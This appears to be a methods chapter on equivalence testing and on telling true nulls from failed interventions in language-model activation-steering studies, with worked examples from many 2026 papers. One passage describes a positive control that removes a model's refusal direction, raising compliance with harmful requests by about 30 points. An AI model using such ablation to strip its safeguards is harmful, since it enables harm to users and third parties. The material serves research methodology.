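When an effect is real but small, a slight change in the margin can change the conclusion. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared two models on a 5-point rating scale, and the 90% interval for the difference ran from +0.002 to +0.229. That interval fits inside the paper's margin of ±0.25 but not inside ±0.2.

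A standard error that is too small leads to false discoveries when a team tests for an effect, but to false claims of no effect in an equivalence test. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning in language models, applied TOST to three repeated runs that differed only through random variation on the server. Such runs can agree closely even if the result would not hold on other questions, and the paper acknowledges that a paired test on its 5,000 individual items would be stronger. A steering team makes a similar mistake if it claims that a recipe has no effect without accounting for the variation between vectors.

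### Choosing the margin

The margin depends on which effects would matter to the people who use the result, so statistical methods can't determine it. A margin that is reasonable for one outcome may be meaningless for another.

For a trait score, researchers often set the margin at a fraction of the standard deviation. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* used 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is about 0.2 standard deviations and less than the typical disagreement between annotators. The audio study notes that its margin of 0.25 is stricter than a common rule of half a standard deviation, which would have allowed 0.44. These conventions are better than nothing, but a standard deviation depends on the choice of prompts, so a team could loosen its margin by adding more varied ones. Disagreement between annotators isn't a very good guide either, because an average shift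 of 3 points over a million answers could matter even if two people may differ by 10 points on one answer.

A known effect on the same scale is a better reference point for choosing the margin. If a system prompt that asks for optimism raises the judge's rating by 20 points, a vector that raises it by less than 5 is a poor substitute for the prompt, so 5 points is a defensible margin for the claim that the vector doesn't work. The same margin might be too wide for a safety claim, such as the claim that steering toward warmth doesn't increase sycophancy.

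A choice rate is easier to interpret, because 5 percentage points means one changed choice in twenty. An increase of that size may be trivial from a starting rate of 50%, but from 1% it makes a rare behaviour six times as common. The design of the test can also suggest a margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, sorts its puzzles into difficulty bands with a tolerance of 10 points and uses the same margin to compare the two languages. All 12 models that scored above the floor passed the equivalence test, including four with statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) also used a 10-point margin for success rates, but its archived materials give no outside reason for it. The estimated differences were about −10 points, so the test did not show equivalence. Had they been −5, readers would have had no way to judge whether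 a claim of equivalence was meaningful.

The margin also has to be smaller than the effect under dispute. *The Deterministic Horizon* used a margin of 5 points to argue against an explanation that predicts an effect of 5 points or more. The paper acknowledges that a result within that margin is still compatible with an effect at the threshold. A steering team that wants to contradict an earlier report of a 5-point effect should therefore choose a margin well below 5 points.

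To set a limit on the loss in a capability score, the team can ask how much loss a user would accept for the change in behaviour, or compare the loss with the score gap between the model and the next smaller one. Reasonable people will disagree about the limit, and the choice matters because nearly twice as many of Raj's operating points passed with a limit of 3 points as with a limit of 1.

Because of such disagreements, it helps to state one margin in advance and also report the results at others. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared several designs for language models that send each word to a few specialized subnetworks. At a margin of 0.02 in the training loss, 5 of 10 pairs were equivalent, and at 0.03 all 10 were. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated answers from ten chatbots. Among the eight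 chatbots with similar scores, all 28 pairs were equivalent at a margin of 5 points, and 24 were at 3 points. The conclusion about chatbots therefore depends much less on the choice of margin than the conclusion about model designs does.

### When nobody declared a margin

A team that chooses its margin after seeing the interval can always find one that passes. In the example with 200 prompts, ±5 fails and ±7 passes. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in models that call software tools, used a margin of ±7 points that a reviewer suggested after the results were known. The study compared versions of the intervention, and the intervals for all five differences fell inside this margin, even at the 98% level used to allow for five claims. The paper calls the result exploratory and notes that nobody had independently shown 7 points to be negligible.

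The alternative is to report the tightest bound that the data support and make no claim of equivalence. This is the end of the 90% interval that lies further from zero:

exclusion bound = |d| + 1.645 × SE

The bound is 3.8 points with 685 prompts and 6.2 with 200. It requires a confidence level and an analysis that the team didn't choose based on its results, but no declared margin. The term comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, which states that its bounds are not declarations of equivalence, because it derived them from the data. One of its experiments tested whether giving an old and a new judge model the same facts about each research proposal would close the gap between their scores. The gap changed by 0.06 standard deviations, and the data exclude changes of 0.143 or more. The bound for the inconclusive Mistral replication is 0.427.

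If the team with 685 prompts declared a margin of 5 points, it can write that steering had no effect large enough to matter by that standard. If it reports an exclusion bound instead, it can write that the data rule out effects larger than 3.8 points. Readers then have to decide whether 3.8 points is small, and their answer may depend on the use they care about. Even a study of ten prompts has an exclusion bound, so reporting one does not by itself show that any effect is small.

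Sometimes the bound is so tight that it hardly matters whether the study set a margin. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open-weight models and asked each model whether its computation had changed. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a stronger report of change than an unaltered one, so guessing scores 50%. Over 11,216 pairs of runs from two of the models, the score was about 50.07%. Ferrara reported the tightest margin the data supported instead of setting one. At the 5% level, the data exclude an advantage over guessing of 0.11 percentage points, which is too small for a useful monitoring system.

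But the bound only covers random error under one way of scoring. Ferrara dropped pairs in which a model's answer was unreadable. Counting unreadable answers as no evidence of a change moved a related measure of discrimination from +0.004 to −0.122, far outside the original 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.006. Neither version shows that the models could report the change, so the broad conclusion holds, but the bound is much less precise than it seemed. Steering can also make answers unreadable, so a steering team should recompute its bound under each reasonable scoring rule and report the widest.

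### When only a loss matters

For capability scores, teams often claim that steering lowers accuracy by at most 2 points, and a gain would do no harm. They then need only a non-inferiority test, the half of TOST that tests against −m, with m = 2. The result supports the claim if the lower end of the 90% interval is above −2, regardless of the upper end.

Suppose accuracy falls by 0.4 points on 1,500 questions, and steering changes whether the answer is right on 5% of them. The standard error is about 0.58 points and the lower end of the interval is −1.35, so the team can claim that any loss is smaller than 2 points. With 300 questions, the lower end would be about −2.5, and the team could not claim this even though the observed loss is the same.

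An observed loss within the limit isn't enough. Xu and Sun, whose steering experiment is described at the end of this section, call a vector useful only if it lowers the average coherence and factual accuracy of the answers by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raises refusals by at most 2 percentage points. These one-sided limits are sensible, but they apply to observed averages. With only a few test situations, a vector whose true loss is 0.07 could easily pass. Raj's rule is stricter because it applies to the lower end of the confidence interval.

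A one-sided test is not enough to show that steering had no effect on a trait. A vector meant to increase optimism might reduce it, and a test that only excludes large increases would classify that reduction as a null result. Similarly, a non-inferiority test does not show that the model's abilities are unchanged, because it does not rule out large gains.

### How many prompts an equivalence test needs

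The sample size follows from the width of the interval. If steering truly has no effect, the team will show equivalence when the observed difference is within m − 1.645 standard errors of zero. For 80% power, the difference may fall outside this range 20% of the time, which means 10% on each side. A normal variable is more than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 10% of the time, so the margin has to equal 1.645 + 1.28 standard errors. For a yes/no outcome with discordance p_d, this gives

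n = (z₀.₉₅ + z₀.₉)² × p_d / m² = 8.56 × p_d / m²

| Margin | Discordance 0.10 | Discordance 0.20 | Discordance 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 85 | 170 | 345 |
| 5 points | 345 | 685 | 1,370 |
| 2 points | 2,140 | 4,280 | 8,565 |

A non-inferiority test can fail on only one side, so 1.28 becomes 0.84 and the multiplier drops from 8.56 to 6.18. With a discordance of 0.20 and a margin or effect of 5 points, a team needs about 495 prompts to show non-inferiority, 620 to detect an effect and 685 to show equivalence.

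These numbers hold only if the true effect is exactly zero. If steering shifts the outcome by 1 point, an equivalence test with a margin of 5 needs about 810 prompts instead of 685. A true shift of 2 points raises this to 1,370, and one of 3 points to about 3,080. Planning for a small nonzero effect is sensible, because a vector that changes the activations will rarely have an effect of exactly zero.

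The invented study would need about 137 prompts for its judge ratings at a margin of 5 points. To support a claim about the recipe using five vectors, with the earlier standard deviation of 0.03 between vectors, it would need at least 1,810 prompts per vector to show equivalence within 5 points, compared with 1,460 to detect a 5-point effect.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives the most extensive tables of this kind, based on measured discordance for 11 families of benchmarks. The derivation correctly uses the one-sided 1.645 for the error rate but keeps 0.84 in the power term. When the true difference is zero, this leaves a 20% chance of failing on each side, so the power appears to be about 60%, not the stated 80%. For MMLU, with a margin of 2 points and a discordance of 0.14, Singh requires 2,164 questions, but 80% power would take about 3,000. Showing equivalence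 here therefore takes more questions than detecting a 2-point difference, which takes about 2,740, whereas Singh remarks that detecting a difference takes more. Singh's numbers are right for a non-inferiority test, though, and can be used unchanged for a claim about loss alone.

### What compressed models show about claims of no change

Singh's audit covers compression, which stores a model's weights with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Developers often call the compression nearly lossless because the model's benchmark score barely changes. Steering researchers make the same kind of claim about capability scores, and the audit shows that readers can usually learn little from such claims.

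Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public records of individual answers. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median share of questions that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right was 12%, about five times as large. The median of the ratios within individual comparisons was lower, at 3.9. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of these the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, compression made 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right.

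An equivalence test would address only the average effect. A steering vector could make a model more sycophantic on some prompts and less so on others, and the average change might still be equivalent to zero. Reporting increases and decreases separately would reveal this. Kaplan's comparison of two runs of the unmodified model would show how much of these changes is sampling noise.

One of Singh's own experiments resembles the problem of choosing examples for a steering vector. It compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both use a small sample of text for calibration. Singh ran both methods on the same five samples. For one model tested on 1,000 arithmetic problems, the difference between the methods averaged 0.6 points but ranged from −2.3 to +2.2 depending on the sample. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the sample.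 A team that used only one sample could have reported a precise difference in either direction.

Singh then audited published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. Of 17 claims from papers, model descriptions and software documentation, 16 met the criteria. None had a numerical margin set in advance, and none came with the individual answers for the benchmarks in question, so outsiders couldn't run the paired test. Five had too little information to assess or used a measure the method couldn't handle.

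Of the other 11 claims, ten had enough questions for a margin of 2 points by Singh's calculation. The original GPTQ paper had 1,838 questions and needed about 2,010, though it had enough under a somewhat lower estimate of the discordance. With the corrected formula, the same ten still have enough, but GPTQ would fall slightly short even at the lower quartile of the discordance estimates. Sixteen claims are too few to describe a whole field, but in this sample the main problem was the reporting rather than the amount of data.

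Singh's reporting standard has five parts, which apply to steering with almost no change:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run a paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report how many individual answers changed, next to the net change.
4. Give the sample size and the size that the margin required.
5. Release the individual answers.

The last part is the easiest to provide and the most useful, since a few thousand answers take up a few megabytes and readers can use them to apply a different margin or check the scoring. Singh found that switching between two standard ways of extracting the final answer changed one model's accuracy from 23% to 57% on the same outputs, a larger change than any effect of compression in the study.

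### Bayesian alternatives

A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the effect lies inside the margin, which many readers want to know. It needs the same declared margin, a prior distribution for the effect, and a cutoff such as 95%. In the earlier example, a flat prior gives a probability of 99% for 685 prompts and 87% for 200, so only the larger sample meets the 95% cutoff. This agrees with TOST, as Bayesian results usually will when the prior carries little information. A prior concentrated near zero could push the 87% over the cutoff, so the team has to justify its prior before seeing the data.

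A Bayes factor instead compares how well the data fit an effect of exactly zero with how well they fit an alternative, which must specify a distribution of possible effects. The result depends heavily on that distribution. The 685 prompts give a Bayes factor of 2.7 in favour of zero if the distribution has a standard deviation of 5 points, and 9.9 if the standard deviation is 20 points. With the wider distribution, even the 200 prompts give a factor of 6 in favour of zero, although their interval includes an effect of 6 points. This is evidence against very large effects, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that the effect is negligible.

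### The competing-target test

In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) use an equivalence test to examine what a steering vector controls. They built vectors for Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and for act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. A Kantian vector might raise a Kantian score by making the model reason more about ethics in general. Comparing it with a random vector can't reveal this, because a random vector doesn't encode a request for ethical reasoning. Xu and Sun therefore compared each vector with the one they built the same way for the other theory.

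They tested Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. To build a vector, they gave the model moral dilemmas with either a neutral instruction or one that defined the theory, and took the difference between the activations at layer 20. They had three recipes for turning these differences into a vector and applied each at two positive strengths, which made six configurations per model. A judge model scored every answer for both theories, giving up to two points on each of three criteria and dividing the total by six. The main measure, specificity, is

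specificity = ½ × [ (Kantian score with the Kantian vector − Kantian score with the utilitarian vector) + (utilitarian score with the utilitarian vector − utilitarian score with the Kantian vector) ]

Before scoring the test situations, the researchers set the margin at 1/12, or half a point on the six-point rubric. They required the same gain before calling a vector useful. As a positive control, they used a written instruction instead of a vector. The same kind of difference was then between 0.74 and 0.98, about nine to twelve times the margin, so the judge could clearly tell the theories apart.

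The main test had eight held-out situations. Each configuration ran many vectors on every situation, but Xu and Sun averaged these into one value per situation, so the sample size was eight. With so few values, they backed up the interval with a sign-flip test. If the true specificity were 1/12 and the values scattered symmetrically around it, each value would be equally likely to fall above or below 1/12. Eight values have 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs, and the p-value is the share of patterns with an average at least as low as the observed one. It can't go below 1/256, or about 0.004. Each configuration then got one of three verdicts:

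| Verdict | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Below 1/12 | The one-sided 95% upper bound is below 1/12, and the sign-flip test confirms it |
| Framework-specific | The estimate is at least 1/12, the 95% interval is above zero, and a sign-flip test corrected for six configurations is significant |
| Undetermined | Anything else |

The upper bounds for all 18 configurations were below 1/12, with the largest at 0.05 in Llama, 0.03 in OLMo and 0.02 in Qwen. A second judge model gave the same verdicts for the configurations it rescored, although the two judges agreed only weakly on the Kantian scores. Xu and Sun also repeated one configuration on 24 new situations. Over all 32 situations, the specificity in Llama was 0.021, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.037. The Llama vectors therefore differ slightly in the intended direction, but too little to be useful. The formal test excludes only a large positive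 specificity, but for this configuration the intervals also exclude −1/12 in all three models.

The null result concerns the difference between two vectors and doesn't mean that either vector had no effect. At the higher strength, 5% of the matched pairs in Llama and 8% in OLMo produced identical answers. None of these matched the unsteered model's answer, so both vectors had changed the answer in the same way. In Qwen, 31% of the pairs produced identical answers, and in most of those cases neither vector had changed the answer.

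Weak steering is the main reason for caution. The higher strength was a sixth to a half of the average shift in activations that the written instruction produced, and two vectors that barely change the answers can't differ much in their effects. When Xu and Sun applied average vectors at the full size of that shift and at twice that size, the results were less uniform. Of the six combinations of model and strength, one was below the margin, four were undetermined, and one, in OLMo, reached a specificity of 0.14. In that case both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one by more, and answer quality fell below the limits.

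They also ran the test on vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. At twice the size of the natural shift, these reached 0.22 to 0.28 in all three models, so the test can detect vectors that control their own targets. This comparison supports the claim that the ethical vectors are less specific than the tone vectors. The stronger claim, that the ethical vectors are interchangeable, is well supported at the weak settings of the main experiment but mostly undetermined at the strengths where the tone vectors worked best.

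## How can one tell a true null from a failed intervention or an insensitive test?

Suppose the optimism vector in the invented study passes an equivalence test, because it changed the judge's ratings by less than 5 points. This direction might play no part in how optimistic the model sounds, but the result could also have other causes, none of which a larger sample would fix. The vector might be too weak, the team might have added it at the wrong layer, or it might carry something other than optimism. The judge might be unable to tell a mildly optimistic answer from a neutral one. Steering might also have turned so many answers into gibberish that the average covers only the answers that stayed coherent.

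| Problem | Check |
|---|---|
| The vector is too weak or in the wrong place | A dose-response curve, which plots the outcome at several strengths |
| The vector does not carry the trait | A manipulation check, which measures the trait itself separately from the main outcome |
| The test cannot register the change | A positive control, which runs an intervention known to work through the same test |
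| Nobody can score the outputs | A count of invalid outputs in every condition |

### Strength and position

The same steering coefficient can be large relative to one model's activations and negligible relative to another's. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered several models toward longer or shorter reasoning. At the steered layer, the activations had an average norm of about 10 in Mistral-7B and 403 in Gemma-2-9B. Mistral's outputs stayed intact only for coefficients between −4 and 4, while Gemma's stayed intact between −200 and 200. A coefficient of 4 would change Mistral's activations by almost 40% of their average norm and Gemma's by 1%. A team that used it in both models could easily mistake a null result in Gemma for evidence that Gemma can't be steered this way.

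Steering strength is more meaningful when measured against the natural gap between the model's activations with and without the trait. *PRISM* reports its strengths as multiples of this gap. The vectors in Xu and Sun's main experiment were weak by a similar measure.

*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026) provides a good dose-response curve. Llama-3.1-8B filled in questionnaires in the role of 100 people while Fan added a gratitude vector, built from people's writing about grateful moments and their morning routines. All ratings are on a 7-point scale.

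| Strength | 0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 3.85 | 3.97 | 4.55 | 5.72 | 6.19 |
| Empathic concern | 6.07 | 6.33 | 6.25 | 6.61 | 6.56 |
| Usable questionnaires | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 72% |

A study that stopped at a steering strength of 1.8 might have reported that the vector has no effect on gratitude. At 3.2, the effect was larger than the 1.10 points Fan got by first having the model write about a grateful moment. If the curve had stayed flat up to the strength at which the questionnaires became unusable, weak steering would have been a poor explanation for the null, at least at those layers. Empathic concern moved less, and unsteadily, but it started less than a point below the top of the scale and had little room to rise.

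Side effects also help to rule out an inert vector. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), steering did not consistently improve a model's answers to 512 test problems, but it did change how long the answers were and how often a program could read the expressions in them. Steering at more points in each solution also mostly increased the number of answers that got worse. An inert vector therefore can't explain the null result on correctness.

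### What the vector carries

Psychologists who want to know whether gratitude makes people kinder first check that their procedure made people grateful. Fan made the same kind of check. Subtracting the gratitude vector barely changed the gratitude rating (3.75, against 3.85 with no vector). The other two ratings didn't change reliably either, but this doesn't show whether gratitude affects them, because the intervention had not reliably changed gratitude itself.

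A second vector, for feeling in control of a situation, raised the model's sense of control from 4.25 to 4.79 and left fatigue nearly unchanged. This null result is more informative, although the fatigue questions were about describing an event, which the steered model had never done.

The steered and unsteered runs must share a prompt format for such comparisons to work. Fan's steered model skipped the writing task, and skipping it raised fatigue from 2.21 to 2.65 even without the vector. Comparing the steered model with an unsteered one that had done the task would have made this increase look like an effect of the vector.

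A vector can also pass a check for the wrong reason. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions in which A always meant that a behaviour was taboo, B that it was normal and C that it was expected. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. With the original letters, steering raised the model's preference for the target answer by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. When A, B and C meant expected, taboo and normal, steering still raised the preference for the old letter by 3.00, but lowered the preference for the intended meaning by 0.33. The effect on the letter was larger than the effect on the meaning under all five reassignments.

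A vector like this could do well on lettered multiple-choice questions but have no effect in open conversation, and researchers might conclude that the trait doesn't generalize. Reassigning the letters at test time would reveal the problem, which doesn't affect every dataset. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgments about everyday actions, the effect followed the meaning of the answer more than its letter.

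For sycophancy, the same kind of check tests whether the model still agrees with users who are right. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested anti-sycophancy vectors on 64 facts, each presented once by a user who had it wrong and once by a user who had it right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, steering raised the score for correcting a mistaken user, which is the number a steering paper would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score for agreeing with a correct user by more than the permitted margin. These vectors seem to make the model more contrary in general, so a null on another measure of honesty would not be surprising.

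### Insensitive tests and positive controls

Bhandari and Wade originally planned to use MMLU to measure whether steering damaged a model's general abilities. They added the vector only at the last token position, and MMLU scoring takes the model's answer from a single pass over the question. The vector therefore acted only once, whereas it acts again with every token when a model writes a long answer.

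MMLU accuracy stayed flat across the whole range of steering strengths. When Bhandari and Wade added the vector at all positions instead, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. The benchmark could register damage, but it was nearly insensitive to the kind of steering they were studying. They switched to GSM8K, a set of maths problems that the model solves in writing, with up to 512 tokens per answer. If they had kept MMLU, an equivalence test would probably have passed, and adding questions would only have made the misleading result more precise.

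*PRISM* uses a positive control to interpret its null results. The control removes a direction that earlier research found to govern whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Removing it raised compliance by 30.6 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B (interval 14.7 to 48.4), but by only 3.4 points in Qwen3-32B. The paper rightly draws no causal conclusion from its steering results for Qwen, because the procedure had little effect there even on a behaviour it was expected to change.

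A positive control is most convincing when it differs from the main test only in the vector. In *PRISM*, the control removed a direction at every layer, but the main test added one at a single layer, so the control's success in Llama doesn't quite show that the main test could have worked. *PRISM* also discloses that its rule for choosing the control direction changed after the data were collected.

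The size of the control's effect matters too. A prompt for extreme optimism may raise the judge's rating by 40 points, which would show only that the judge can detect a change that large. The invented team could add a prompt for slight optimism and check whether the rating still rises.

Some outcome measures are insensitive because they record only changes of answer. In Qwen3-14B, Luo and colleagues found that steering increased the model's preference for correct answers on a new set of claims by 0.37 on a log-probability scale, without a detectable change in accuracy. Few preferences had switched from the wrong answer to the right one. A judge model can also be insensitive. Luo and colleagues compared their automatic judge with three human raters and found an agreement score of 0.56, below the 0.80 they had required in advance, so they treated the judge's results as descriptive.

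### Outputs that nobody can score

Strong steering breaks outputs, and the usual ways of handling broken outputs can create or hide an effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered models as they wrote stories, using a vector meant to raise or lower the share of social events, such as quarrels or reconciliations. A story with no recognizable events scored zero.

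In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, Gemma-4-31B showed no detectable change up to a strength of 4, in units of the natural variation along the vector. At a strength of 8, both directions lowered the score, and most of the stories had degenerated. At 16, every story had degenerated, so both directions lowered the score by the entire unsteered average of 23.67 points. Without the count of degenerated stories, this would look like an effect in the opposite direction for one of the vectors. The pilot shows only that none of the tested strengths was usable for Gemma, and a strength between 4 and 8 might have worked.

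Dropping the broken outputs can bias the comparison, because steering affects which outputs survive. Suppose the invented team tests whether model A picks the optimistic task on 600 prompts, and it does so half the time without steering. With steering, 60 answers are unreadable and half of the other 540 are optimistic, so the rate among readable answers is unchanged. But the rate across all 600 prompts could be anywhere from 45%, if none of the unreadable answers had been optimistic, to 55%, if all of them had been. That is a change of −5 to +5 points before any sampling error, so the team can't claim equivalence at a margin of 5 points without a further assumption about the missing answers. Jung and colleagues kept every story in their main analysis and warned against treating the surviving subset as a replacement.

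Sometimes the error is in the scoring program. Bhandari and Wade found that their program for reading answers to maths problems had missed 1,644 correct ones. One steering run in Llama had failed a reliability rule under the old scoring but passed after the correction. They published the change and applied it to every condition, including those with no vector.

Scoring probabilities instead of text avoids parsing but can hide the same problem. Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, scored chest X-ray models by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. In one steered condition, the two words together had a probability of 0.0002, so the score compared two answers that the model would almost never have given.

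### A null with a weak positive control

Several of these problems occur together in a study of gambling choices. People tend to take different risks after a paper loss than after a settled one. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguishes settled outcomes from open ones. On held-out prompt pairs from the same set, the settled version scored higher along this direction 91% of the time. They then steered the model along this direction and asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level between 1 and 5.

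The study tested five steering strengths from −50 to +150 on 648 prompts, of which 473 to 483 gave usable pairs. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs, and the median change was zero at every strength. The zero median is weak evidence against an effect, because it could occur even if wagers rose on 40% of the prompts. The averages are more informative, but the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. If the paired differences had a standard deviation of 200 francs (a guess), the 95% confidence interval for the largest average increase would run from about −3 to +33 francs.

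Walsh and Barkett argue that weak steering can't explain the result, because even weak steering should have produced some reversal when applied in the opposite direction. But a vector too weak to work in one direction would normally be too weak in the other. In the reverse run, at −50, the wager rose by 12 francs, more than at +50, so the small increases are probably noise or a general effect of disturbing the model.

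The positive control does not establish whether the result is a true null, a failed intervention or an insensitive test. Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether each outcome was settled or open. Steering at +100 raised the share of "settled" answers from 0.140 to 0.198, and steering at −100 lowered it to 0.120. Both shifts were in the expected direction but small, and the unsteered model was right only 52% of the time. The control also used a slightly different vector, built from all the data, and some of its prompts contained the instructions twice. For these reasons, Walsh and Barkett treat the control as diagnostic.

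Of the 648 answers steered at −50, 222 also broke the required format of two whole numbers. The rate depended on which language model had written the prompt, with 106 failures in 216 answers for one model, 70 for another and 46 for the third. Walsh and Barkett found similar results when they kept only the well-formed answers, but those answers came disproportionately from certain prompts.

The study supports only the conclusion that adding this vector at the last token position of layer 18 did not noticeably change the typical wager. Walsh and Barkett acknowledge that other layers or positions might give a different result, and they propose testing layers 14 to 22. They also make the broader point that researchers can read information from activations without being able to control behaviour through it. This is plausible, but an intervention that failed or barely worked would produce the same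 result.

### Random vectors as controls

Matched random controls, best known for guarding against false successes, can also reveal an effect that a general disturbance has hidden. In the main experiment of Jung and colleagues, on OLMo-3.1-32B, one random vector lowered the share of social events by 6.6 points at a strength of 16, with an interval from −11.2 to −1.9. The real vector raised the share by 17.1 points compared with no steering, and by 23.7 compared with the random vector. If the real vector's own effect had been only 6.6 points, the disturbance would have cancelled it, and a comparison with the unsteered model would have shown no effect. Jung and colleagues used only one random vector, which they call a limited control, and another might have raised the share.

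Farina and colleagues compared each steering vector in each of three models with 20 random vectors. They measured F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, on 624 X-rays. In one model, CheXOne, the F1 scores for all three steering vectors fell within or near the range for the random vectors.

In another model, MedGemma, a vector for pneumonia raised F1 from 0.58 to 0.87, and so did a vector that merely favoured saying "Yes". When the cutoff was optimised separately for each condition, the unsteered model scored 0.89 and neither vector improved on that. The steering had changed how readily the model said "Yes" without improving its diagnoses. Comparing against the "Yes" vector showed this much more clearly than comparing against random vectors could have.

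A random vector is a weak control because the model may be insensitive to most directions. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors of equal length. In Qwen, three structured comparison vectors had effects between 0.612 and 0.665, larger than the 0.544 of the vector for the target task. Comparing the target vector only with a random one, which had an effect of 0.175, would have made it look successful. In Llama, the target vector had an effect of 0.824 and no comparison vector exceeded 0.085.

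Researchers therefore build controls that resemble the real vector more closely. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two. One uses random vectors that vary in the same pattern as real activations, to test whether any typical direction would move the outcome. The other repeats the whole procedure with shuffled training labels, to test whether it produces an effect without the information in the labels.

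Raj compared the real vectors with three types of control across 109 operating points. The real vectors had an average gain of 0.124, while random vectors of the same length, vectors from shuffled labels and vectors matched on their side effects all had gains near zero. But with only 20 draws of each type, the p-value for one operating point can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048. Raj treats these comparisons as descriptive.

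### SteerCheck

Luo and colleagues studied what such controls can establish. Their main audit tested a contrastive activation addition vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, using 128 test items. They matched the real and null vectors on off-target KL divergence instead of length. KL divergence measures how far the steered model's probabilities for the next token, q, have moved from the unsteered ones, p:

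KL = sum over all tokens w of p(w) × log [ p(w) / q(w) ]

The off-target measure is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It was computed over 16 tokens on neutral prompts unrelated to sycophancy, then averaged. Each vector's coefficient was chosen to bring this average to between 0.09 and 0.11, without using any sycophancy scores.

Matching vectors on off-target KL ensures that each one disturbs the model's ordinary predictions by the same amount, which matching on length does not. For small interventions, this KL is approximately ½c²vᵀFv, where c is the coefficient, v is the vector and F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to movement in each direction. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of vᵀFv. When the KL is equal, we can compare how much of each vector's disturbance goes toward the trait.

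The null vectors came from three families, with 320 draws each:

- Isotropic vectors point in a completely random direction.
- PCA vectors are random mixtures of the eight directions in which the activations vary most.
- Sign-randomized vectors use the same pairs of examples as the real vector, but a coin flip decides whether to reverse each pair's difference before averaging.

The real vector raised the average score, a log-odds contrast between two answers, by 4.23. Luo and colleagues required it to beat each family at a corrected p-value below 0.01.

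| Family | 95th percentile of null effects | Null vectors that did at least as well | Corrected p-value | Verdict on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Pass |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Pass |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | Non-pass |

The number of draws limits how small these p-values can be. If k of B null vectors do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). Holm's correction multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three. In an initial screen with 100 draws, even a vector that beat every null vector would have had a corrected p-value of 3/101, or 0.0297, so the screen could not have reached the 0.01 threshold. Reaching that threshold takes about 300 draws. With 320, the minimum is 3/321, or 0.009.

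The real vector failed the test against the sign-randomized family because four null vectors did as well as it did, and the test allowed at most two. Luo and colleagues later reconstructed all the null vectors and measured their alignment with the real one by cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular and −1 for opposite. The four had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93, so they were close to being copies of the vector they were used to test.

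High cosines with the original direction were common among the sign-randomized vectors. Across the family, the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.577, compared with 0.014 for isotropic vectors, and 25.3% of them exceeded 0.5. This happens because the differences between paired examples share part of their direction. If every pair gave exactly the same difference, flipping some of the signs and averaging would always give a vector pointing along the original direction or directly against it. Real differences are only partly shared, but the shared part still points along or against the original direction after the flips. Adding more pairs doesn't reduce the alignment, because it shrinks the shared part and the rest at the same rate. In 21 combinations of Qwen-family model, layer and training set, the standard deviation was never below 0.44.

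The overlap does not invalidate the p-value, whose validity depends on whether the sign of each pair would be arbitrary if the vector carried no trait. Luo and colleagues kept the non-pass as their official verdict. But to pass, the real vector had to beat vectors that are often similar to it, which is a much harder test than most readers would assume.

The real steering vector's effect clearly depends on its direction, although many other vectors have much the same effect. Null vectors nearly perpendicular to the real one had about 29% of its effect, those with cosine similarities around 0.3 had 73%, and those around 0.9 had 97%. Reversing the real vector changed the score by −3.90. These measurements come from one trait at one layer of one model.

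### Why a non-pass is not equivalence

To pass the complete SteerCheck test, a vector must beat all three families both on average and on its seventh-worst item out of 128. The second requirement prevents a good average from concealing harm to a minority of items. The anti-sycophancy vector failed it against every family. Because a vector must succeed in all six comparisons, a non-pass can come from whichever comparison is least able to detect a real effect.

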